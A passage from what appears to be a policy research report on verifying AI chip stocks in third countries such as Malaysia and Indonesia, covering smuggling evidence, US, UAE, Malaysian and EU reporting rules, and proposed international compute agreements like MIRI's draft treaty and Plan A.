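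Power figures are more informative when investigators already know the tenant. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit rented 18 MW from the data centre company DayOne, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. That is enough power for about 15,000 H100s. All 136,000 of Megaspeed's GPUs would need at least 160 MW, and more if many were Blackwells. Because Megaspeed had other landlords, investigators would need all its rental contracts to tell whether it ever had enough power to run everything it bought.

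Chips in storage use no power, so supplier records are better evidence of them than power use. Gigabyte's serial numbers identified the first buyer of the system in Shanghai, but only after reporters had found those numbers in Chinese documents, and they did not show how the system reached China. The host government may not have such records. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers.

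Inspectors can count chips exactly, but only at addresses they know. Customs inspections catch some chips in transit, but the known seizures are tiny compared with estimated smuggling. Malaysian officials seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in October 2026 and 72 in June, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the two seizures took about 800 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China in 2025 is 280,000 chips.

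Whistleblowers can report a small cluster or a warehouse that satellites would miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowing should work better as the amount of hidden compute grows. A million H100s in clusters of 5,000 would occupy 200 sites, each with people who install, power and repair the machines.

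CNAS proposes rewards for people who report export violations, modelled on an American programme for securities fraud that has helped authorities collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. A reward is worth less to somebody whose government ordered the concealment, and Baker and colleagues list protection from state suppression as one of the problems to solve. National intelligence agencies can work without the consent of the state under investigation, but third parties have trouble verifying the agencies' findings.

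### Follow the chips or look for the buildings?

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification should focus on tracking chips from the factory onward rather than on searching for data centres. They give three reasons. Developers may be able to train one model across many small, distant clusters, so the sites that matter could be too small to find reliably. Requiring every medium-sized data centre to admit inspectors would expose sensitive government computers and waste effort on buildings with no AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips, which is few enough to monitor.

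The Megaspeed case supports much of this. A comparison of two chip counts revealed boards in a warehouse, which a satellite search would not have found. But the case also shows how quickly tracking can fail after the first delivery. Nvidia did not stop its partners from supplying a customer that Nvidia itself had blocked, and Gigabyte did not know that its system was in Shanghai. The plan needs a continuing duty to report resales and moves, or chips with built-in location verification, and CNAS recommends both.

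Tracking chips requires a starting count, because vendors sold most of today's chips without having to track them. Scher and Thiergart would get that count from self-reports and physical inspections, so its accuracy would depend heavily on owners' honesty.

How much a small hidden cluster matters depends on the purpose of the regime. Scher and Thiergart consider a determined state that secretly breaks a limit on large training runs, and in that scenario a few dozen hidden clusters could be decisive. A small cluster matters much less when the aim is to measure how much compute countries have, because missing one with 5,000 H100s changes the 2025 world total by 0.025%. Looking for buildings also works much better for that aim, because fewer than a hundred giant campuses hold nearly half of the world's AI compute.

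The argument for relying on chip records is weakest for chips made in China, because outsiders cannot track them from the factory without Beijing's cooperation. Images of large data centres may be better evidence of those chips than anything in the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would probably benefit from monitoring both data centres and the supply chain. Chip records seem the better main source outside China, with site searches as a check, but those roles may have to be reversed inside China, at least until inspectors get access.

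### Mistakes made in good faith

Estimates of China's stock of AI compute show how large an unintentional error can be. ChinaTalk commissioned two estimates in 2026 and kept the work separate until both were complete. One added up China's supply from legal purchases, smuggling, domestic production and rentals abroad. The other estimated how much compute China's AI models would need for training and use. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

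The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the supply-side estimate has a wide 90% range, from 1.8 to 4.8 million. If both methods were unbiased and had errors of that size, they would land within 10% of each other by chance about one time in five. ChinaTalk is confident that the figure is right within an order of magnitude, but would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that. It attributes the uncertainty mainly to smuggling and to how little anyone knows about Chinese use of foreign data centres.

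Legal purchases are the most certain part of the total because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, but ChinaTalk's estimate still ranges from 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents.

The choice of unit can change an estimate of compute as much as missing data can. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so these chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But it has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's estimated total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million.

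Comparing figures from different dates also causes errors. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows by about 27% in three months. Two governments that always own the same amount of hardware could honestly declare totals that differ by that much if they report three months apart. Growth probably also explains much of the difference between ChinaTalk's 2.8 million in April 2026 and the roughly 6 million that its November figures imply. At the global growth rate, 2.8 million would have become about 4.9 million in those seven months.

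### How the errors compare with a mid-sized host

Indonesia is a reasonable example of a mid-sized host. The table compares its documented compute, the 84,000 H100-equivalents at Oracle's Batam site, with the errors and gaps in larger counts. Where the source gives a range, the size listed is the high end minus the low end.

| Source of doubt | Size in H100-equivalents | Multiple of Indonesia's documented stock |
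|---|---|---|
| China's total stock, ChinaTalk's 90% range | 3.0 million | 36 |
| Smuggling to China through 2025, Epoch AI's 90% range | 1.3 million | 16 |
| A 5% error in world sales through 2025 | 1.0 million | 12 |
| Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records | about 180,000 | 2 |
| China's legal purchases, ChinaTalk's range | 175,000 | 2 |
| Chips in the four newest buildings at DayOne Nusajaya | about 140,000 | 1.7 |
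| Megaspeed GPUs that Nvidia had not catalogued | about 111,000 | 1.3 |

The uncertainty about China's stock alone equals about 60% of all the AI compute that third countries probably host. Indonesia's whole documented stock is smaller than the unexplained part of one company's imports. We could not tell from a world total whether Indonesia had declared its chips, because its stock is too small to change the rounded figure.

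Counting the compute in Indonesia itself should be much easier. Oracle presumably knows how many chips it has on Batam, and a 10% error would amount to only 8,400 H100-equivalents. Malaysia's compute is harder to count because the country has more chips, more owners and a busy re-export trade. If Malaysia declared its stock from import records, and most of the uncatalogued Megaspeed GPUs had entered the country and then left for China, it could unintentionally include roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents that were no longer there.

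## What must third countries and their data centres report today?

No international rule requires third countries to count the AI chips on their soil, and most existing reporting goes to the US government. American export law covers most advanced AI chips even when they are abroad, so the US government can demand information from sellers and foreign data centres as a condition of supply. Host governments often know much less. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked the United States for a list of chip buyers and told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

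### The framework that Washington never enforced

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have created something close to a worldwide record of AI chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, could buy unlimited chips. Buyers in China, 22 other countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau could expect to be refused chips. Everyone else, including buyers in Malaysia, the UAE, India and Brazil, needed licences, with a default cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country.

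TPP is the measure of chip performance in American export law:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The default cap therefore equalled about 50,000 H100s, and a country could have up to twice that if its government made security commitments. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia now holds nearly 12 times the default cap.

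Despite the cap, American cloud companies could have sought a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they would have had to report to BIS and keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, but these small orders still carried reporting duties. According to a summary on JD Supra, the buyer had to sign a certification and tell BIS on reaching the yearly limit. BIS also had to receive notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, or about 200 H100s. Together with licence applications for larger orders, these notices would have given Washington a detailed record of deliveries to the third group.

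Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. It formally withdrew the framework in November 2026. An older requirement, in force since November 2023, was unaffected and obliges sellers to get a licence to export advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS confirmed this requirement in guidance in May 2026.

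### Licences and reports under the November 2026 rule

The replacement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. Because of an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The rule has two main controls, one based on who uses a data centre and the other on which country the chips go to.

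Under the first control, a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. ChinaTalk puts this at about 760 H100s, which is equivalent to just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell cabinets and would need less than 1 MW. The threshold is about 0.13% of the estimated capacity at Nusajaya. If data centres share workloads through a network, their combined capacity counts towards the threshold.

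The threshold applies to the compute that the restricted companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. The reports therefore cover Chinese use of foreign compute, but the rule was never meant to measure a country's total compute.

The control also covers a data centre with a non-Chinese customer that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Sellers must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight read the rule as presuming that the seller knows of restricted use if the data centre cannot or will not answer. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) treats a refusal as a warning sign that the seller must resolve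 before shipping. Under either reading, a data centre that wants more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to answer.

The duty continues after delivery, a rare case of American reporting duties applying to chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre must get its own licence if it later starts renting more than the threshold to restricted companies. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn buyers of this requirement.

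Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This requirement may produce more new information than any other part of the rule, because the largest known sites with Chinese tenants, in Johor, hold over a million H100-equivalents. However, A&O Shearman point out that the rule doesn't define the "significant volume" of compute to which the provision applies. The natural reading is 12 million TPP.

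Sellers need no licence if restricted companies use the compute only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The exemption excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and a company relying on it must submit an online report. The exemption could matter in Johor, where the probable main tenant is ByteDance, which runs one of the world's best-known recommender systems. ChinaTalk warns that BIS alone will decide how broadly to read the exemption and how to check it. The same chip can rank videos and later train a language model, so a report filed once would be weak evidence of how it is used.

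The second control requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Future deliveries to Oracle's site on Batam in Indonesia should therefore appear in those reports, while a local company's order would appear in a licence application.

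These monthly reports are the closest thing to a compute declaration in current American rules, but they record shipments rather than the stock of chips on a given date. Anyone wanting a total for Malaysia would have to add the chips that arrived earlier. If compute in the five countries kept growing at the world rate of 2.6-fold a year, chips delivered after November 2026 would make up about 62% of the stock by November 2027 and 85% a year after that. The licence requirement will probably slow that growth, so the older chips will remain a large share of the stock for longer.

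The rule also gives BIS more information about chip production. Factories and packaging firms anywhere, including Taiwan's TSMC, now have fewer ways to clear an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight note that Israel-based designers cannot qualify as "authorised", so they need specific approval. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed by ChinaTalk. From licence applications for such chips, BIS would learn about foreign designs that American companies' sales records do not cover.

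### How solid the rule is

A company that challenged the rule could argue that BIS lacks the power it now claims. BIS once advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises both points. BIS may also change the rule after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

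The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but Commerce has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Commerce will. BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, which is manageable, although its processing times have risen sharply in recent years.

Even full enforcement would leave large gaps. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently apply to Chinese companies renting from data centres inside the United States. A French buyer with no restricted customers generally needs no licence, so BIS receives no application. If a factory in Taiwan assembles the servers and ships them straight to France, American customs officials have no record either.

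BIS also advises companies to report their own past violations of an older control. BIS claims in the rule that this control already covered data centres where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and companies that agree may well not report.

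### Fewer licences for the Gulf

The UAE's closer relations with Washington have reduced the need for licences, and so the information that licensing provides. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in force since 10 July, lets Emirati government agencies, the local companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, receive advanced chips without a licence. Both the recipient and every end user must be on the approved list. The exemption for government agencies does not automatically extend to state-owned companies.

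The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the two companies "become U.S. companies" or successfully apply to BIS by then. The rule does not limit how many chips an approved company can buy, so if the reported allowance of about 100,000 chips a year for G42 or Oracle still applies, it must come from a separate agreement between the governments.

Sellers must still keep records of shipments made under licence exceptions, but the rule does not require anyone to report regularly how many chips are in the UAE. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods the rule covers, which include military equipment. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE to help monitor trade.

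Chip exports to Saudi Arabia still need licences, with a presumption of approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Saudi company Humain and the UAE's G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The department did not say in its announcement what the companies must report.

In 2026 the UAE proposed a system to show where US-origin chips are and who uses them. It would cover the members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips and other materials for AI. A working version would record both the host country and the tenant, which no current rule does for a whole group of states. But it is only a proposal, and it would not cover Chinese-made chips or hardware in countries outside the group.

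### Malaysia starts to count

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Since July 2025 it has required permits for US-origin AI chips that leave the country. Those permits record which chips leave legally, but without an import record officials cannot tell how many should still be in the country.

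Malaysia's government plans to close part of this gap by requiring data centres to disclose how many GPUs they import, how much electricity they use, where they are and who operates them. Ministers expect to introduce a data centre bill in 2027. But the duty would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A national total compiled under this law would therefore leave out clusters of Huawei chips.

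Naming the users will be difficult. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, but the trade ministry does not yet have operators' data on their Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Companies that supply only the building and power may not know who uses the chips. Nvidia may know more than the Malaysian government, since it requires its cloud partners to provide some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

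Electricity figures will not show how many chips a building holds, because chip models differ so much in efficiency. Chips also do not necessarily draw their rated power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. To be useful, a Malaysian declaration would therefore have to list chip models, and preferably serial numbers. Johari has not said whether the law will require either, or whether officials will inspect sites.

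### Energy and model reporting in Europe

The European Union imposes two relevant reporting duties, and neither produces a count of AI chips. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report their IT power, energy and water use, and other measures of efficiency to a European database each year. The public sees only totals. Sites used exclusively for defence or civil protection are exempt.

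The 500 kW energy threshold is low enough to be useful, because a data centre of that size filled with AI chips would hold roughly 400 to 600 H100-equivalents, less than the threshold in the American rule. But a bank's servers and an AI cluster can have the same IT power, so that figure alone doesn't show which of them a data centre houses.

The second duty comes from the EU's AI Act and applies to developers of general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model has used, or will clearly use, more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If training achieves 40% of that speed, the calculation is:

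10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about a month, and one of 760 would take just over a year. The duty to notify applies to models on the European market, so an American developer that trained such a model in Texas must notify the European Commission, while a European data centre that only runs finished models need not. Notifications show who trains large models, but they are poor evidence of where the chips are or how many a country has.

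Rules elsewhere serve similar purposes. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models above a training-compute threshold. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, aims to protect data centres of 1 MW or more from attacks and failures. Neither creates a chip register, and it is unclear whether the governments of South Korea, Britain, Japan or India keep a confidential count of the AI chips in their countries.

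The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who reports, and to whom | What it counts | Minimum size | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework, 2025 (never enforced) | Exporters and buyers, to BIS | Chips shipped | Notice before shipments of about 200 H100s | Everything, since it never operated |
| US data centre control, November 2026 | Exporters and data centres, to BIS | Compute available to restricted companies | About 760 H100s | Compute with no restricted users |
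| US licences for five countries | Exporters, to BIS | Advanced chips shipped | No general minimum | Earlier deliveries, Chinese-made chips |
| US monthly reports for the same countries | Exporters, to BIS | Shipments to American-owned buyers | No general minimum | Earlier deliveries |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Exporters keep records | Approved recipients and users | None | A regular count of chips |
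| Pax Silica system (proposed) | Not settled | Location and users of US-origin chips | Not settled | Chinese-made chips, non-members |
| Malaysia's disclosure law (planned) | Data centres, to the Malaysian government | GPUs imported, power, location, operator | Not settled | Chips outside US controls |
| EU energy reporting | Data centres, to a European database | IT power and energy use | 500 kW | Type and number of chips |
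| EU AI Act | Developers, to the European Commission | Training compute per model | 10²⁵ operations | Location of chips, compute for running models |

### What one state could learn about another

The US government may soon know more than the Malaysian government about the AI chips in Malaysia. If the Johor data centres apply for licences by February, BIS will learn how perhaps a fifth of all AI compute in third countries is used, in addition to its records of new shipments. It will know much less about compute in Norway, Japan or India unless it asks Nvidia and the other American designers for their sales data.

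Little of this information reaches anyone else. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications to buy H200s became public through a disclosure in the House of Representatives. Even a friendly government can have trouble getting answers. Singapore's authorities said they "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Malaysia says it would give American officials details of particular data centres on request, but in December it was still waiting for a list of the chips' buyers.

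China would learn least from official reports. Its companies know what they rent in Johor, but Beijing has no access to the American records.

European energy totals are public, but a rival government could not closely estimate a country's AI compute from them. Suppose a country reports 1 GW of IT power across all its data centres. If AI uses 10% of that power and runs on hardware as efficient as Colossus 1, the country has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If AI uses 30% and runs on hardware as efficient as the newer chips in Colossus 2, it has about 354,000.

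## What do proposed international agreements ask of third countries?

The two most detailed proposals would put almost every AI chip in third countries under inspection, while the United States and China would make most of the decisions. In return, third countries would get access to chips, AI services or technical help. Other proposals would give them lighter duties or none. All of these plans come from researchers, and no government has adopted one. But in September 2026, concerns about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

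The two detailed plans are meant to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They call for declarations of compute mainly to enforce limits on training, so they would track much smaller holdings than a count of national compute would require.

### A limit of 16 chips

The strictest proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction.

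The draft prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single server with eight B300s equals about 20 H100s, so it would exceed the limit. The threshold in the American rule of November 2026, about 760 H100s, is almost 50 times higher. A limit of 16 would affect many universities and medium-sized companies, including those in countries with no large AI data centre.

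The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, 16 H100s, could pass the 10²² threshold in about 18 days but would take five years to reach 10²⁴.

That safety margin would shrink as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, five H100s could do the work of 16 after one year, and a single H100 could do it after two and a half. This trend is their main reason for restricting AI research as well as chips. The coalition's technical body could also change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, subject to objection by the agreement's Executive Council. A third country that accepted the limit of 16 might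 soon have to declare much smaller clusters.

Members would look for existing chips using mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence, and would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites, at least at first. MIRI adds in a follow-up that credible suspicions could trigger an inspection within 24 hours.

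Some critics consider the search for old chips pointless because new production will soon far exceed them. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the 39 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2026 will make up about 6% of the total sold by September 2029. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. That is right for a ban on large training runs, but a 6% gap would be tolerable in an estimate of the world total.

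The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". That wording seems to favour producers such as South Korea and the Netherlands over hosts such as Malaysia. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary participants because they control crucial parts of the supply chain.

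Each member would have to gather its chips into "domestically controlled" clusters. In Johor, this could require the Malaysian government to take much more control over foreign companies' hardware.

States that did not join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. If a state appeared to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware and, in extreme cases, destroying the project. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters, so it could not build up a stock of chips as a member and then leave with them.

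Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. Richer members would also share costs with poorer ones, because MIRI expects the cost of monitoring to deter small countries in particular. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the harder obligations later.

### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. It presents this scenario, called "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction.

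The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, lists its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with their government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, which would help investigators track them after the first delivery. The rules apply to AI chips as a category, and Alexander mentions no minimum number. Data centres that train models would also have to enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. This would give third countries information they rarely get about what the United States and China are doing.

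Under Plan A, the United States and China would audit each other's licensed data centres ("whitesites") and the factories that supply them. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander writes that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. He also reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide and chipmakers have customer records for the chips held elsewhere.

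If 98.5% of the 39 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2026 were accounted for, the remaining 1.5% would be about 585,000, almost exactly the estimated size of DayOne's Nusajaya campus. The evidence on smuggling suggests that 98.5% would be difficult to reach. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China through 2025 equals 3.3% of the total sold by then. Even if every other chip were accounted for, the two governments would still have to find more than half of the smuggled ones, or China would have to declare them.

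The hidden share seems to come from the plan's analysis of covert projects. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes that analysis as estimating that China could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The range is an 80% confidence interval, so the 98.5% figure roughly reflects its pessimistic end.

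Alexander also says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips were in monitored sites, which is a much stronger claim. China hosts only about 10% of the world's compute, so 1.4% of the world total would equal about 14% of China's stock. American negotiators would find a 14% gap much more worrying than a 1.5% gap.

The paper's median estimate is that a covert project could obtain 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That would be 0.75% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029 in the paper's scenario. The paper calculates that even a project with 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves itself. It argues that computing power drives much of AI progress, and its plan would also hold back algorithmic advances that could leak to the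 project.

A reader asked what would stop a hidden team from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to develop. Members of the team proposing the plan acknowledge that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The calculation therefore supports the plan less strongly than its precise percentages suggest.

Third countries have a small part in the deal. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. He thinks the deal doesn't strictly need them because no other country could do much with AI. That is hard to reconcile with the plan's own 1.5% margin of error, since three sites in Johor hold nearly 3% of the world's present compute. The US and Chinese governments could perhaps reach much of that compute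 through the companies that own or rent the chips.

Alexander also says that the chip factories and designers are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". That description understates the bargaining power of Taiwan and South Korea, whose firms hold the production records needed to check a global count.

The plan would spread compute more widely over time. According to Alexander, the plan's forecast for 2035 is that about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. If the United States and China were both among those countries, one to four third countries would have such a company.

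### Smaller bargains

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the plan, now favour steps that need no treaty. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between purposes such as research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports.

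Lifland would place the duty on the companies that use the chips. OpenAI could therefore report compute it rents in Malaysia or the UAE, even if the host government did nothing. But Lifland warns that companies could get around almost any restriction by moving prohibited work to unmonitored compute. An auditor would need a complete list of a company's sites, which host countries could help provide.

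*Proving the Negative*, published by War on the Rocks in 2026, considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare training runs above a set size in advance and allow monitoring. The agreement would not limit how large the runs could be. The article covers only the two leading powers to keep the analysis simple, but it says a real agreement would need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services.

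The paper's main warning is that closer inspection gives a rival more confidence but can also expose secrets. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven, and the talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. That judgement would be harder for a data centre in a third country, where an inspection could also expose information about the host government or tenants from other countries.

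Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and states without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This arrangement would suit a country such as Malaysia, which is already planning its own disclosure law, because its data centres could continue to report to a national regulator. The import ban, which is the main penalty, would have less effect on a state that could buy enough chips from a supplier outside the agreement.

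The Oxford Martin report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), studies how to verify agreements and does not propose a treaty. Harack finds workable approaches for some kinds of AI activity but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Harack also argues that research and policy changes now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. A separate verification study by Baker and colleagues concentrates on work that uses thousands of chips for months. A declaration threshold based on that scale would exempt most of the small clusters that MIRI wants to monitor.

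*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a plan without declarations, in which "bridge powers", including European states, would pool their compute to build their own frontier models. According to the paper, existing, planned and achievable capacity would probably be enough for this within a few years, but these countries would need much more investment to keep up. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China.

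The size of that pool would depend on who controls the hardware, since American companies own much of the compute in third countries. Participants would need an inventory of the chips they could use, which could also serve as a declaration. Pooling conflicts with MIRI's draft, which would prohibit any new frontier model, including one trained by a group of bridge powers.

The table compares the proposals that include some form of declaration. A dash means that the sources discussed here give no figure or rule.

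| Proposal | Who declares | Minimum size | How others check | States that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Members, partly through mandatory reporting | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Inspectors, chip tracking, intelligence | No chips; sanctions or force against dangerous projects |
| Plan A | Chip factories, buyers and data centres | No minimum for AI chips | American and Chinese auditors, sales records | Chips go only to licensed buyers |
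| Secure Chips Agreement | Companies, to national regulators | – | An international agency certifies national rules | No imports of advanced chips |
| Declared training runs | United States and China | Not fixed | Monitoring of covered chips | Outside the simplified case |
| Compute allocation reports | Leading AI companies | – | Independent auditors | No duties for states |

### Who would settle a dispute?

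Plan A describes in detail how the two governments would watch each other, but gives much less detail on how they would decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the scenario, illustrates this with an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the work but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents threaten each other until they reach a compromise. More generally, the scenario bans practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

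The critic argues that governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute by force. A procedure for settling disputes is more necessary here because the plan lets each side cripple the other's computing infrastructure. Giving other countries a vote could break a deadlock, but neither the United States nor China would want a third country to have the deciding vote. China might also object if a group of democracies could outvote it.

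Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought shared information and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present race. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a starting point, but it does not address the critic's objection that governments may refuse to sign without a procedure.

The objection is weaker against a simple exchange of declarations, because countries can count chips without a vote. But someone would still have to decide what happens when the counts disagree. If Malaysia were an observer with no vote, and it declared 1.2 million H100-equivalents while American sales records showed 1.3 million, the United States could accuse it of hiding chips and also rule on the accusation.

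### Watching the chips and watching the users

Critics also fear that universal monitoring would give governments too much power. Plan A would let governments physically tap data centre traffic in readable form, according to the same critical response. The plan promises consumers that some AI services will not store their conversations, but it caps the services with the firmest guarantee at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Oracle's Batam site alone is almost that large. The critic sees nothing to stop the United States or China from keeping the monitoring and dropping the privacy rules.

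Alexander defends the plan by comparing its chip rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He expects the rules to make AI chips perhaps a few percent more expensive. He also points to American rules from January 2026 that require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security and to submit chips to an outside laboratory.

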